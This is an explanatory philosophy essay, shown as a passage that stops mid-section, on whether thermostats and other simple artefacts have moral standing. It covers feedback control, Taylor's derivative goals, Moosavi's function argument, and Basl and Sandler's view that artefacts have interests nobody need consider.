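# Whether Thermostats and Other Simple Artefacts Matter Morally in Their Own Right

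## What a thermostat does, and what it would mean for it to count

A thermostat holds a temperature near a chosen value by switching a heater on and off. It is one of the simplest artefacts (things people make for a purpose) that anyone would describe as having a goal, and philosophers use it, along with knives, tractors and cars, to test theories of moral standing. Something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that others have reason to consider its interests even if nobody else cares about it. Most people assume that human beings have moral standing, and many think that animals that can suffer have it too. Some environmental ethicists also include plants and fungi. The question about thermostats grew out of the dispute over plants, mostly as an objection. Critics argued that a theory that included trees would have to include household machinery as well.

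### The mechanism

Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces control engineering with a furnace and a thermostat. They form a feedback system, in which a sensor measures the quantity being controlled and the measurement affects what the system does next. Somebody chooses a target temperature, called the set point, which is 20 °C throughout what follows. A sensor measures the temperature of the room. A controller compares the reading with the set point and switches the heater on or off, which changes the temperature that the sensor measures. The sensor and the controller are usually in the same box on the wall, while the heater is elsewhere.

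Almost all domestic thermostats run the heater at full power or not at all, according to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*. If the switch worked at exactly 20 °C, the slightest noise in the reading would flick the heater on and off, so designers leave a gap. With half a degree on either side, the rule is:

- at or below 19.5 °C, the heater goes on;
- at or above 20.5 °C, the heater goes off;
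- anywhere in between, the heater stays as it was.

The course notes *Relay Control* give the general form. For a set point $S$ and a tolerance $d$, the heater goes on when the temperature $T \leq S - d$, goes off when $T \geq S + d$, and otherwise keeps its previous state. The notes put the typical tolerance for home heating at 0.5 to 1 °F, and half a degree Celsius is 0.9 °F, so the example is realistic. Because the heater keeps its previous state between the two thresholds, the temperature alone does not determine whether it is running at 20 °C. It is on if the room is warming up from 19.5 °C and off if the room is cooling down from 20.5 °C. The device therefore has one bit of memory, which records whether it last switched the heater on or off.

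Now suppose it is winter, the room is at 20.2 °C and cooling, and someone opens a window. The room loses heat faster, so the reading drops to 19.5 °C sooner and the heater comes on. If the heater supplies more heat than the window lets out, the room warms to 20.5 °C, the heater goes off, and the cycle repeats, with the heater staying on longer and off for less time. If the night is cold enough and the window is open wide enough, the heater runs without a break, but the room settles at, say, 16 °C and never returns to the set point. This second case matters most for the moral question because the thermostat is working but is kept from its target. The essayist Brian Tomasik also uses the example of an open window to press that question.

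Feedback makes it tempting to say that a thermostat has a goal. A heater on a timer would give out the same heat whether the window was open or shut, which engineers call open-loop control. The Pearson chapter calculates the difference feedback makes for a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. On a 1% slope, a controller that ignores the speedometer lets the car lose 5 miles per hour, while one that uses it cuts the effect of the slope by a factor of 101. A system with feedback ends up near the same state from many starting points and despite many disturbances, and "its goal is 20 °C" is a compact way of predicting that for a thermostat.

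The phrase is also a little loose. The loop keeps the sensor's reading steady, which may differ from the temperature of the house. One of the textbook's authors installed new ovens on the other side of the wall from his thermostat, and now he freezes in his study whenever dinner is baking on a cold day. The temperature also doesn't stay strictly inside the band. In the University of Exeter simulation of a small cooker, the swings are clearly wider than the gap between the switching points because the heating element stores a good deal of heat.

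### Standing, weight and a good of one's own

A visitor who smashes the thermostat wrongs its owner, and perhaps also a lodger who spends the night in the cold, but neither of these wrongs is done to the thermostat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity as having moral status, or moral standing, when there are moral reasons, for its own sake, to treat it in certain ways. Reasons that merely concern the entity are not enough. Kant held that we should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead us to mistreat people, and someone who accepts only that reason grants animals no moral standing. Likewise, a parent who stops a child from kicking the thermostat only so that the child learns not to break things grants the thermostat no moral standing.

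One way to isolate the question is to imagine a case in which the thermostat's fate affects no person. Suppose the owner has left the house with the power still on, and nobody will ever come back. A passing stranger could smash the thermostat or leave it alone, and smashing it would not give the stranger bad habits. If there is still a reason to leave the thermostat alone for its own sake, then it has moral standing.

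Moral theories differ on what standing is. For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, a being has standing if its welfare counts toward that total. On other theories, a being has standing if there are reasons to act for its sake that can conflict with maximizing total welfare, and a person who unjustifiably ignores those reasons wrongs that being. Talk of "wronging the device" fits these other theories, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilitarians could adopt it too.

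Moral weight is how much a being's interests count against those of others, once the being has standing. It could be minute. The encyclopedia gives the example of a fingernail, which has no standing, so nobody needs a reason to cut it up and throw it away. Treating something with even the lowest degree of standing this way would require some justification, though a weak one might be enough. Almost everyone would find it absurd to keep an empty house heated for the thermostat's sake, but this intuition can't prove that thermostats lack standing, because we should also expect it if they have standing and so little weight that the gas bill outweighs it.

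A thing has a good of its own, or has interests, if events can be good or bad for it and not only for someone else. Most writers treat this as a precondition of moral standing, since it is hard to see how one could act for the sake of a thing that nothing can benefit. The bioethics chapter *moral status* defines a thing as having moral status if and only if it has interests and moral agents have obligations, based on those interests, about how to treat it. According to the chapter, cars and paintings lack moral standing because they have no interests. A thermostat could also fail to meet the definition if it had interests but moral agents had no obligations based on them.

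We ordinarily say that sunlight is good for a sugar maple and acid rain is bad for it, even though the maple doesn't want sunlight or want to avoid acid rain. *Taking* an interest in something means wanting it or caring about it, which requires a mind, whereas *having* an interest in something means only that it is good for you. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, the philosopher Parisa Moosavi uses "interests" in the second sense, interchangeably with "a good of one's own". She notes that some authors, including Paul Taylor, use "having interests" to mean taking an interest, and so speak only of an organism's good.

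What people want often differs from what is in their interest. A smoker wants a cigarette that is bad for her, and a newborn has an interest in a vaccination that it cannot conceive of. But smokers and newborns both have minds, so these cases show only that a being can have an interest in something without caring about it. They leave open whether something that cares about nothing can have interests. Sentientists deny that it can, because they hold that only beings capable of suffering and enjoyment have interests.

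Ordinary language is little help here. Moosavi observes that when people say handwashing is good for a kitchen knife, they typically mean that it helps the knife work well. Similarly, "Dust is bad for the thermostat" most naturally means that dust makes the thermostat work less well. She allows that remarks about what is good for a tree might be metaphor too, or a projection of our own interests, unless someone can say what makes them true.

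### The Problem of Scope

Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing has moral standing, needed a basis for a tree's interests that did not depend on feeling or on what people want from trees. Most of them chose goal-directedness. In 1978, Kenneth Goodpaster appealed to the "obvious tendencies" of plants to maintain and heal themselves. Taylor described an organism as a goal-directed centre of life pursuing its own good. Moosavi calls the shared reasoning the Function Argument and reduces it to the inference that all living organisms have a good of their own because they are goal-directed, functionally organised systems. For example, a tree's roots are there to take up water and nutrients, so watering the tree is good for it. A fungus's spores are there to start new individuals, so pouring acid on the fungus is bad for it. Biocentrists could speak of such purposes without relying on theology,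 because philosophers of biology now have several accounts of function that require no designer.

Critics replied that the same inference applies equally well to machines. A chef's knife has a curved blade so that it can rock and a sharp edge so that it can cut finely. Each part has a function and the whole has a purpose, so by the same reasoning the knife has a good of its own. Joel Feinberg raised this objection in 1974 and Steve Sapontzis in 1987, and both thought the conclusion absurd enough to defeat the argument. *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* reports the version in Frederik Kaufman's 1994 essay *Machines, Sentience and the Scope of Morality*, which says that if a tree, which feels nothing, has interests and a claim to moral consideration, a machine does too. More recent writers call this the Problem of Scope. In other versions, the unwanted result is that the argument also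 covers flames and hurricanes, or species and ecosystems.

A thermostat is a harder case than a knife. A knife has a function but does nothing to bring about its end, whereas a thermostat registers a departure from its target and starts a process that corrects it. In 1980 Jay Kantor based the interests of plants on their "self-regulating and homeostatic functions". Homeostasis means holding a condition steady against disturbance, which a thermostat does for a room's temperature. But Kantor added that such functions preserve the integrity of the organism, and switching at 19.5 °C does nothing to preserve the thermostat. A biocentrist who relies on this difference has to show that it matters morally.

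Accepting Kaufman's conditional leaves open whether artefacts have interests. Feinberg and Sapontzis argued that since machines plainly have no interests, goal-directedness cannot be what gives plants theirs. The philosopher John Basl, who has written on the subject both alone and with Ronald Sandler, accepts the conditional and concludes that artefacts do have interests. Most biocentrists deny the conditional and look for a difference between the two kinds of goal, as Taylor did when he called the goals of machines derivative. Moosavi judges that the discussion so far has left the problem unresolved, and offers her own answer.

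### From mechanism to moral claim

Part of the trouble is that "the thermostat has a goal, so it counts" packs several inferences into one. Moosavi separates two of them in Basl's version of the argument, from functions to ends and from ends to interests, and adds that having interests is at best necessary for moral standing. With the question of whose goal it is made explicit, the route from the box on the wall to a claim on the rest of us has four steps:

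1. The device has a goal.
2. The goal is its own.
3. Reaching the goal benefits the device.
4. That benefit gives others a reason to act.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. An exercise routine, to use an example of Moosavi's, has a purpose, but its success benefits the person doing the exercises, and nobody supposes that it benefits the routine. When the window is open and the room is stuck at 16 °C, it is easy to agree that something has missed its target but much harder to say for whom, if anyone, that is bad.

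The five main positions on simple artefacts differ over which of these steps they accept. Taylor and those who follow him grant that the thermostat has a goal but deny that the goal is its own, because it derives from the purposes of the people the device serves. Basl accepts ownership and benefit and rejects only the last step, holding that the interests of artefacts are real but generally have no moral significance. Tomasik accepts every step and gives the device some very small moral weight, because on his view any internal goal structure counts, meaning any set of parts that embodies a target and drives the system towards it, whoever made them. On the organisational account, a part's function is its contribution to keeping a self-maintaining system, and so itself, in existence. This supports rejecting the second step, since a thermostat's switching warms the room but does nothing to keep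 the thermostat going. Sentientists can grant the goal, and even its ownership in some engineer's sense, but still reject the third step, because on their view nothing is good or bad for a thing that can neither suffer nor enjoy.

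## The view that a thermostat's goal belongs to the people it serves

The usual view in environmental ethics is that a thermostat has no interests because its goal belongs to someone else. In *Consider the Xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj argue that some machines should receive moral consideration, but they acknowledge that almost everyone in the field disagrees. They draw from the literature three conditions that they think even a strict environmental philosopher would have to accept as jointly sufficient: being an individual, being alive and pursuing "non-arbitrary biological goals" such as preserving or replicating oneself. A thermostat meets only the first. It clearly isn't alive, but it is much less clear in what sense keeping a room at 20 °C is arbitrary.

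### Original and derivative goals

Goodpaster's 1978 paper gave biocentrists a reason to care about interests. As *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* summarises the argument, ethics is mainly about doing good and avoiding harm, so we need to know which things can benefit, and the plausible candidates are things with a good of their own. Moosavi groups Goodpaster with J. L. Arbor and Paul Taylor, who held that living things have ends of their own while artefacts somehow get theirs from us.

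Taylor put this view most explicitly, in his book *Respect for Nature* (1986). He called a machine's goals "derivative" because its functions come from the purposes of human agents, and a living thing's goals "original" because its functions do not. Only original goals, he argued, can give a thing a good of its own. The distinction is important to his theory because, according to the lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he also held that all organisms, including humans, have equal inherent worth. If having a goal were enough to qualify, it is hard to see why a thermostat would not have as much worth as a person.

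The distinction has an obvious appeal. If the owner set the dial to 20 °C because she shivers at 17 °C, we can explain why 20 °C matters by talking only about her. An oak's roots reaching water, by contrast, matters because the oak itself will otherwise die. A sentientist can resist the claim about the oak, though. Sapontzis pointed out in 1987 that a tractor "needs" oil although the farmer is the one with an interest in oiling it, and he said the same of the farmer's wheat and its water. So Taylor has to explain "derivative" in a way that covers the tractor but not the wheat. Critics complained that he had neither done this nor explained why a derivative goal couldn't be a thing's own.

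### Varner's appeal to natural selection

In 1998 Gary Varner tried to use natural selection to distinguish organisms from artefacts. He relied on the selected-effect account, which says that a part's function is the effect for which it was selected. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped ancestors survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today. On Varner's view, an organism has a biological interest in whatever would fulfil such a function in one of its parts, so an oak has an interest in water. A thermostat's functions come from its designers' intentions, so they give it no interests.

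Varner's proposal at least replaces Taylor's metaphor with a factual test. Moosavi still counts it among the clearly unsuccessful replies, mainly because Varner never explains why the kind of selection should matter to whether a thing has a good of its own. A manufacturer also selects when it tests several switches, drops the ones that stick and keeps the one that holds a room at a steady temperature. It uses that switch because of what earlier switches like it did. Varner would have to explain why natural selection gives a thing interests but a manufacturer's selection does not.

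Varner's test also seems to admit things that nobody wants to include. Mark Bedau has argued that populations of clay crystals, which replicate in a simple way, can meet the conditions for natural selection, and Sune Holm used such cases against it. Basl and Sandler object instead that the test excludes organisms designed by synthetic biologists.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

If someone turns the dial from 20 °C to 25 °C, the thermostat works exactly as before, except that both switching points are five degrees higher. Nothing in the device makes one setting better than the other. A setting of 20 °C is better only because somebody feels cold below it, finds 25 °C stuffy, or pays the gas bill. The human body, by contrast, holds its own temperature near 37 °C, and a person whose temperature falls to 27 °C is in danger of dying.

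An arbitrary goal can still belong to whoever has it, so the case can't rest entirely on the arbitrariness of the thermostat's setting. A boy who supports Leeds because his uncle once took him to a match could as easily have supported Sheffield, but he is still the one who is miserable when Leeds lose. The arbitrariness of the setting shows only that the thermostat supplies no reason to prefer that number to another.

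A more serious objection is that, without people, a thermostat has nothing to succeed or fail at. Suppose a contact opens at 20.5 °C, the current stops and the room begins to cool. Then suppose the contact sticks instead and the room climbs to 28 °C. We can describe both sequences equally well in physical terms. We call the switching a success and the sticking a fault because we wanted a room at about 20 °C. If nobody had ever wanted one, the argument goes, neither would be a success or a fault.

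When people call a thermostat faulty, they apply a standard that comes from outside the device. Someone might object that the thermostat has its own standard, because its settings determine where it ought to switch. But suppose a thermostat is badly calibrated, so that its dial reads 20 °C while it reliably holds the room at 17 °C. It does nothing wrong by the standard of its own mechanism, since it corrects every departure from 17 °C. Its owner still says it is faulty, and a repairer would agree with her.

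The example gives this view some support but doesn't settle the matter. A defender of internal goals can say that the device really has the goal of 17 °C, and that its owner complains only because her goal is different. But the defender then needs a reason to call 17 °C a goal, which the device can succeed or fail at reaching, when it could just be the temperature at which the room settles.

### The argument set out

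The case against the thermostat's moral standing can be put in steps. It draws on Taylor and Moosavi, but neither states it in this form.

1. A thing has moral standing only if it has a good of its own.
2. A thing without a mind has a good of its own only if it has a goal of its own.
3. A state is a thing's goal, and more than a state it tends to reach, only if reaching it counts as success.
4. Whatever counts as success in a thermostat does so only because of its relation to people's purposes.
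5. A goal that depends on other people's purposes in this way is derivative, and belongs to them.
6. So a thermostat has no goal of its own.
7. So a thermostat, which has no mind, has no good of its own and no moral standing.

Most writers accept the first premise, but the second is more open to dispute. According to Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, Hoły-Łuczaj argued in 2019 that physical artefacts have an interest in continuing to exist and keeping their identity, because they are physical individuals that people can affect. Smashing a thermostat would then damage that interest even if the goal of 20 °C were entirely its owner's. However, a pebble is also a physical individual that people can affect, so her argument seems to give thermostats and pebbles the same status. It also does not support the idea that having a goal is what counts.

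One can also deny artefacts moral standing without appealing to goals. According to Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, Benjamin Hale argues that we have already considered an artefact morally in its natural form, so considering it again as an artefact would count it twice. This assumes that the copper in a thermostat mattered morally when it was still ore. Taylor could not accept that, because he confined moral standing to living individuals.

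Most of the dispute is over premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 is that people's purposes are what make the thermostat's switching a success, and premise 5 is that the goal therefore belongs to those people. Taylor asserted something close to both but gave no theory of what a function is.

### Functions that presuppose a beneficiary

Moosavi's "The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests" (*Synthese*, May 2024) starts from the value-based account, the theory that calling something a function already assumes that someone or something benefits from it. Its defenders include Bedau and Peter McLaughlin.

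Part of the case for this theory comes from effects that explain why a thing is where it is but that nobody would call functions. In an example from Bedau, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays put, but nobody would say that the stick is there in order to create a backwash, or that it has malfunctioned if it drifts free. According to Bedau and McLaughlin, the backwash is not a function because it isn't good for anyone or anything. We say that the heart's function is to pump blood because we take the result, such as the animal's survival, to be good.

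Varner tried to derive a present benefit from facts about the past, which Moosavi thinks cannot work. Even if a thing exists today because it performed some task in the past, it doesn't follow that performing the task is good for that thing or for anyone else. On the value-based account, the beneficiary explains the function, so a function is evidence that there is a beneficiary somewhere but doesn't create one.

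Her version of the Function Argument keeps the usual premise, P1, and adds three more:

- P1: Living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organised systems.
- P2: To ascribe a function is to presuppose a beneficiary, which has a good of its own and benefits when the function succeeds.
- P3: At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends and interests of anything outside the organism.
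- P4: The beneficiary of those functions cannot be outside the organism, so it must be the organism itself.

The conclusion is, as usual, that all living organisms have a good of their own. P2 leaves open who or what benefits from a function, so the difference between organisms and artefacts depends on who or what the beneficiary is.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, because only pumping serves the animal. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but its function is to carry people, because that is what they find useful. In both cases, the function benefits something other than the thing that has it. Moosavi calls the heart's end derivative because it counts as an end only through its relation to the animal's ends, such as maintaining itself and developing. The car's end is derivative in the same way, through its relation to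 the user's ends. A dog's survival, by contrast, is the dog's own end whether or not anyone relies on the dog.

The same reasoning applies to the thermostat, which clicks, uses a little current and keeps the room near 20 °C. Only the last of these is its function, because the people in the house want to be warm. Its sensor's function is to register the temperature so that the switching works, which also serves those people. The heart's valves similarly serve the animal, but the chain of purposes can end there, because the animal doesn't have to be for anything.

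### Causal and constitutive dependence

Basl and Sandler object that many goals exist because of somebody else yet still belong to whoever has them. Moosavi replies that their objection concerns the wrong kind of dependence. Causal dependence concerns how a thing came to exist with its capacities, whereas constitutive dependence concerns what makes one of those capacities a function. A thermostat depends causally on the people who built it, but her argument doesn't rely on that. She claims that its switching is a function only because of its connection with human ends.

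To separate the two, she imagines an artefact that pops into existence without us, with all the usual parts and capacities. Nobody made it, so it doesn't depend on us causally. Yet it wouldn't be supposed to do anything in any sense, and it wouldn't be failing if it did nothing. We would still regard a lion or a tree as goal-directed if there were no humans.

Suppose a perfect duplicate of a thermostat forms by chance on an uninhabited planet, connected to a source of heat, and holds a cave at 20 °C until its contact corrodes and the cave grows hot. On Moosavi's view, nothing has gone wrong in the cave. Anyone who thinks the device has at least missed its target rejects premise 4 of the reconstructed argument, and the case gives them no further reason to change their mind, because people who doubt the value-based account will also doubt its verdict here. The case is still useful for showing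 what the account implies.

Daniel Nicholson observed in 2013 that we ascribe functions to whole artefacts as well as to their parts, but in organisms only to the parts. This offers the view some support without relying on imaginary planets. We can easily say what a thermostat is for, but an oak isn't for anything unless somebody planted it as, say, a windbreak, in which case it is partly an artefact. Nicholson explains the difference by arguing that ascribing a function to a thing implies that something else benefits from its operation, and that nobody thinks of an organism's operation as benefiting anything outside it.

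Ecologists speak of the role of earthworms in the soil, which is an awkward case, though perhaps a role need not be a purpose. The observation is also about how people describe things, so while it fits Moosavi's theory well, someone who thinks we habitually overlook the interests of machines would also expect us to talk this way.

### The charge of circularity, and what the argument leaves open

Moosavi denies that the argument is circular, though she admits that the objection is "not entirely off base". If functions presuppose beneficiaries, anyone who says that an oak's roots have a function has already granted that something benefits from them, so the argument can seem to assume from the start that the oak has interests. But philosophers of biology argue about P2 on grounds that have little to do with environmental ethics, and people who deny that plants have interests usually do so for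 reasons unconnected with the theory of function. They could therefore accept P2 independently and then discover that it commits them to something they had denied. She also points out that P2 implies only that there is some beneficiary, and that P3 and P4 are needed to show that it is the organism.

That seems enough to answer the charge, but sentientists still have a reply. They can accept P2 but argue that, because nothing in an oak can benefit, its roots don't have functions in P2's sense. Biologists are unlikely to stop talking about what roots are for, but they may not need to. As Moosavi notes, many philosophers of biology now think that biologists use several notions of function for different purposes. A sentientist could say that the notion botanists use doesn't imply a beneficiary.

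The value-based account is contested, because many philosophers of biology hold that a scientific account of the world should not refer to value. McLaughlin replies that we cannot simply assume that value is not an objective feature of nature, and that we should be open to accepting that it is if explanations in biology turn out to need it. Larry Wright, who originally proposed explaining functions by the causal history of the things that have them, has since adopted a value-based view. Moosavi doesn't try to settle the dispute. She says that if the value-based account fails, so do her argument for the interests of organisms and her explanation of why artefacts are different.

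She also says that her argument draws out what we are already committed to when we regard something as functionally organised, and cannot be used as an independent test of which things have interests or what those interests are. She therefore concludes only that the functional organisation of artefacts gives us no reason to ascribe interests to them.

The reconstructed argument goes further because its conclusion is that thermostats have no moral standing. That conclusion depends on premise 2, which excludes every other way a mindless thing might come to have a good of its own, and Moosavi doesn't argue for that premise. Finding one beneficiary also doesn't rule out another, since a walk with a guide dog can be good for both the owner and the dog. We can explain why warming the room is the thermostat's function by mentioning only the people in it. This removes one reason to think the thermostat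 benefits too, but it doesn't prove that only the people benefit.

### Conflicting wishes and empty houses

So far "the people it serves" have all wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that the manufacturer designed the thermostat to hold whatever temperature the dial shows, and that the landlord, who owns it, has set it to 17 °C and locked the cover. The tenant wants 21 °C, and she has found that holding a bag of frozen peas against the box makes the sensor read cold and keeps the heater running.

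Moosavi holds that the person using an artefact doesn't determine its function. A driver may use his car to intimidate cyclists, but that doesn't make intimidation the car's function. She leaves open whether the function comes from the intentions of the designer or maker, or from how people in general use such things. On both views, the tenant's thermostat is for holding the room near the set point, and the frozen peas prevent it from doing so, even if the tenant is pleased.

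The landlord chose 17 °C. If the tenant has a right to a warmer flat, the landlord ought to change the setting, and neither of them needs to consider the thermostat's wishes, because it has none. The beneficiary can be someone other than the person who turns the dial, or even an animal, as when someone sets a thermostat to keep a pet gecko warm. Moosavi writes of artefacts as serving human ends, but P2 also allows for the gecko, which is still separate from the thermostat.

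The thermostat in the abandoned house is harder to classify. Like the artefact that pops into existence, it has nobody to serve, but it once had a maker and a user. Moosavi says that artefacts have functions because they serve our ends, or because people intend or expect them to. If past intentions are enough, the abandoned thermostat still has the function of keeping the room at 20 °C, and it malfunctions if its contact sticks, though nobody is worse off. If a function requires someone who actually stands to benefit, as P2 suggests on its most natural reading, the thermostat lost its function when the last person left.

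If a thermostat's goal depends constitutively on people, the thermostat can lose that goal without any change inside the box. This may seem odd, but a banknote also stops being legal tender when the central bank withdraws it, even though the paper stays the same. If squatters moved in and liked the warmth, the thermostat would have a function again.

On either reading, the passing stranger has no reason to leave the thermostat alone for its own sake. If he opens a window and the room stays at 16 °C, the thermostat is no worse off on this view, even though the room is colder than its owner once wanted.

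## The view that artefacts have a good of their own that we need not consider

In 2013 John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that thermostats, cars and almost all other artefacts have a good of their own in the same sense as trees do. On their view, the stranger who opens the window does make the thermostat worse off. They were mainly interested in synthetic organisms, which are living things but also artefacts, since biologists design and build them. To find out whether such an organism has interests, they first asked why acid rain is bad for a sugar maple, and their answer also applied to household appliances. They found this easier to accept because a thing can have interests that nobody is obliged to consider. In later work Basl argued that we can disregard the interests of artefacts, and eventually that we can disregard those of plants as well.

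### How selection gives a thing ends

The argument relies on the selected-effect account of function, which Varner had used to exclude artefacts. Basl and Sandler explain the account using nectar, which attracts animals that spread pollen. Flowers have nectar today because it attracted pollinators to their ancestors, and those ancestors left more offspring as a result. On the selected-effect account, this history, not the present effect alone, makes it true that a flower produces nectar in order to attract pollinators, even though neither the flower nor anyone else ever had that purpose in mind.

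What nectar is for depends on why it came to exist, which can differ from why it persists. Suppose a new predator stops the flowers from making pollen, eats their nectar and kills any flower that has none. The nectar now persists because it feeds the predator, but that isn't what it is for.

Basl and Sandler use this distinction to answer a well-known objection that Christopher Boorse raised in 1976. In Boorse's example, a scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break persists because it releases gas, so a careless version of the account implies that releasing gas is its function. Basl and Sandler reply that the leak explains only why the break persists, since something else caused it.

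They accept that "function" has other legitimate uses, such as describing the role a part plays in a larger system. But they think only a history of selection can explain how a part of a mindless thing is there *for* something, and so how the thing can have ends.

### The two parallel arguments

The link between ends and interests is what Basl and Sandler call the Sufficiency Thesis. It states that if a thing is organised towards goals, then it has a good of its own, and those goals determine what is good for it. They put the thesis to work in two arguments that differ only in who or what did the selecting:

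| | Non-sentient organisms | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural selection favoured their parts and processes because of the effects these had in their ancestors. | People selected their parts and processes because of effects that served people's ends. |
| 2 | If a thing's parts and processes have a history of selection, the thing is organised towards goals. | The same. |
| 3 | If a thing is organised towards goals, it has a good of its own (the Sufficiency Thesis). | The same. |
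| 4 | So non-sentient organisms have a good of their own. | So almost all artefacts have a good of their own. |

The "almost" allows for things that people make by accident. A thermostat clearly belongs in the right-hand column, because its maker chose each part for what it contributes to keeping the room near 20 °C. If the Sufficiency Thesis is true, an open window that keeps the room at 16 °C is bad for the thermostat, and shutting the window would be good for it.

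### Three ways to respond

Basl and Sandler admit that the second conclusion is counterintuitive. They regard the first premise of each argument as plainly true, so they think we must deny that selection gives things goals, deny the Sufficiency Thesis, or accept that artefacts have a good of their own.

The first option has some appeal, because the selected-effect account gives odd results about things with no history. A flower that formed by pure chance would have no good of its own, even if it were identical to one in a meadow. Basl and Sandler keep the account anyway, because they know of no other that explains why acid rain is bad for a maple. (Sune Holm, who debated the matter with Basl in 2012, thinks self-maintenance explains it better.) A biocentrist who gives up the account to exclude thermostats may therefore have to exclude maples too.

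The second option requires a difference between organisms and artefacts that affects whether a thing has interests. Organisms are alive, but pointing this out without explaining why it matters only restates the view that needs defending. Organisms also respond to disturbances and repair themselves. Some machines do too, to a degree. A computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines infected files. Basl and Sandler say that thermostats would pass a test of this kind, although a chair would not. They add that organisms respond and repair themselves only because doing so helped their ancestors, and that living things might have evolved without either ability.

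The remaining differences concern where a thing's goals came from and whom they serve. Basl and Sandler reply that a dog bred for herding still has interests, as does a child whose parents steered her towards music.

That leaves the third option, which they try to make less strange by imagining the world after human beings have died out. They find it plausible that sitting in water would still be bad for a cast-iron pan, and that catching fire would still be bad for a computer. When people say that water is bad for electronics, they may mean that it is bad for the electronics themselves. The example won't persuade everyone, since someone who imagines a rusting pan may still be judging it by what pans are for.

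### Basl's first reasons for disregarding artefacts

Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, argues that even if a thermostat has interests, for practical purposes we owe it nothing. He calls the interests that come from goal-directed organisation "teleo interests", and distinguishes them from psychological interests, which require a mind that can like or dislike things. His Comparable Welfare Thesis holds that if plants have teleo interests, machines without minds have them too. He doesn't insist that teleo interests exist.

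Basl gives two reasons for setting a machine's interests aside. The first is that we mostly want to use machines for their intended purpose, so our interests and theirs seldom conflict. Someone who sets the thermostat to 20 °C and lets it run is doing what is good for it. There are exceptions even in ordinary use, such as his example of a driver who brakes so hard and so often that the brakes wear out.

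The other reason is that legitimate psychological interests always take precedence. Basl first considers someone who doesn't want children and chooses to be sterilised. The operation frustrates the ends of the reproductive organs, but it is permissible because of what the person wants. He then considers a case on a larger scale, in which biologists want to grow a million trees and destroy them to learn something about the origins of plant life. Basl thinks they may do so if the experiment has no bad side effects. He concludes that we may recycle our computers "with impunity".

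The million trees show less than this if we take them as a matter of weight. Let $K$ be the importance of what the biologists learn and $w$ the weight of one tree's interest in surviving. The experiment is permissible as long as

$$K > 1{,}000{,}000 \times w,$$

which puts an upper limit on $w$ but is compatible with its being greater than zero. To get the stronger result, that psychological interests win however many trees are at stake, we have to assume that the verdict would stay the same for a billion trees or a trillion. Basl anticipates a critic who denies even the original verdict and accuses him of begging the question. He answers that every thought experiment will beg the question against somebody, and that he has little more to say to a person who disagrees about the value of such research.

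He also considers wanton destruction, where no legitimate interest favours destroying the artefact. Few people want to destroy a million computers for no reason, he says, and anyone who did would be acting wrongly for several other reasons, so we needn't ask whether the computers' interests add another. This is reasonable practical advice, but it doesn't help with the abandoned house, where the stranger would harm no person and gain nothing by smashing the thermostat. If the thermostat has an interest in working, nothing outweighs that interest, and the 2014 paper gives no reason to ignore it.

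### The last woman on Earth

Basl's book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) adapts a case that environmental ethicists have long discussed, in which the last man alive must decide whether to wipe out all the remaining non-sentient life before he dies. In Basl's version, as Moosavi reports it, the last woman on Earth is deciding whether to shut down or destroy the artefacts around her, which no later person will need. Basl expects us to agree that she has no obligation to leave them alone. She may therefore smash a thermostat, for example, without wronging it.

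*The Death of the Ethic of Life* then applies this result to plants. Dunnington, reviewing the book, describes its argument as a dilemma for biocentrists. Either plants have no interests, and so no moral standing, or their interests come from selection, in which case corkscrews and computers have interests too. If interests were enough for moral standing, a corkscrew would have it, which Basl thinks nobody will accept. He therefore accepts that plants and artefacts have interests but denies that this gives them moral standing.

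A biocentrist might reply, as Varner would, that only natural selection gives a thing interests. According to Dunnington, Basl thinks this is backwards, because purposes are usually thought more evident where there is a designer. If only undesigned things could have ends, plants that God had made for a purpose would have none. Dunnington suggests that a religious biocentrist could instead hold that only things God has selected for a purpose have interests. He also suggests basing the standing of plants on something other than their interests.

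Moosavi doubts that the last-woman case supports the conclusion Basl draws from it. She finds it plausible enough that the woman has no obligations to her artefacts. But this could be because their interests are unimportant or because they have no interests, and we can't tell which from the case. Someone who thinks that a thermostat, like a pebble, has no interests will also say that the woman may smash it.

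One could reply on Basl's behalf that the parallel arguments are meant to show that artefacts have interests, and the case is meant to test only whether those interests matter. This answers the objection only for people who already accept the parallel arguments. Anyone still undecided may reasonably treat the verdict about the case as evidence against those arguments. The interests of people and dogs give us reasons to act, and if the supposed interests of a thermostat never do, the simplest explanation is that it has none.

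Moosavi therefore asks Basl to explain why real interests should count for nothing, and she doesn't think his two reasons from 2014 explain it. People do sometimes use machines against their function, as the tenant with the frozen peas does. She also doesn't see why even our weakest whims should take precedence. Basl limited the claim to "legitimate" psychological interests, which might exclude some whims, but he gave no test of legitimacy.

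The original last-man case is also a problem for the extension to plants. Many people think it would be wrong for the last man to destroy the last forest, but see nothing wrong with the last woman smashing her thermostat. A biocentrist can take this as evidence that the two kinds of interest differ in importance, even if nobody has yet said why. Basl could answer that a forest is also beautiful, ancient and irreplaceable, and that our reluctance to destroy it may have nothing to do with what is good for each tree. It would be fairer to compare the thermostat with a single dull weed, and people's reactions to those two differ much less.

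### Clay crystals

Premise 2 of both arguments makes a history of selection sufficient for having goals. Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, argued that some crystals have such a history, although nobody would say that they have goals. Suppose crystals grow in the clay of a stream bed, break up, and seed new crystals with the same pattern of flaws. Crystals with one pattern make the clay stickier, so fewer of them wash away and they seed more new crystals. Over time that pattern spreads. The crystals are now sticky because stickiness helped earlier crystals multiply, just as flowers have nectar because it helped earlier flowers reproduce.

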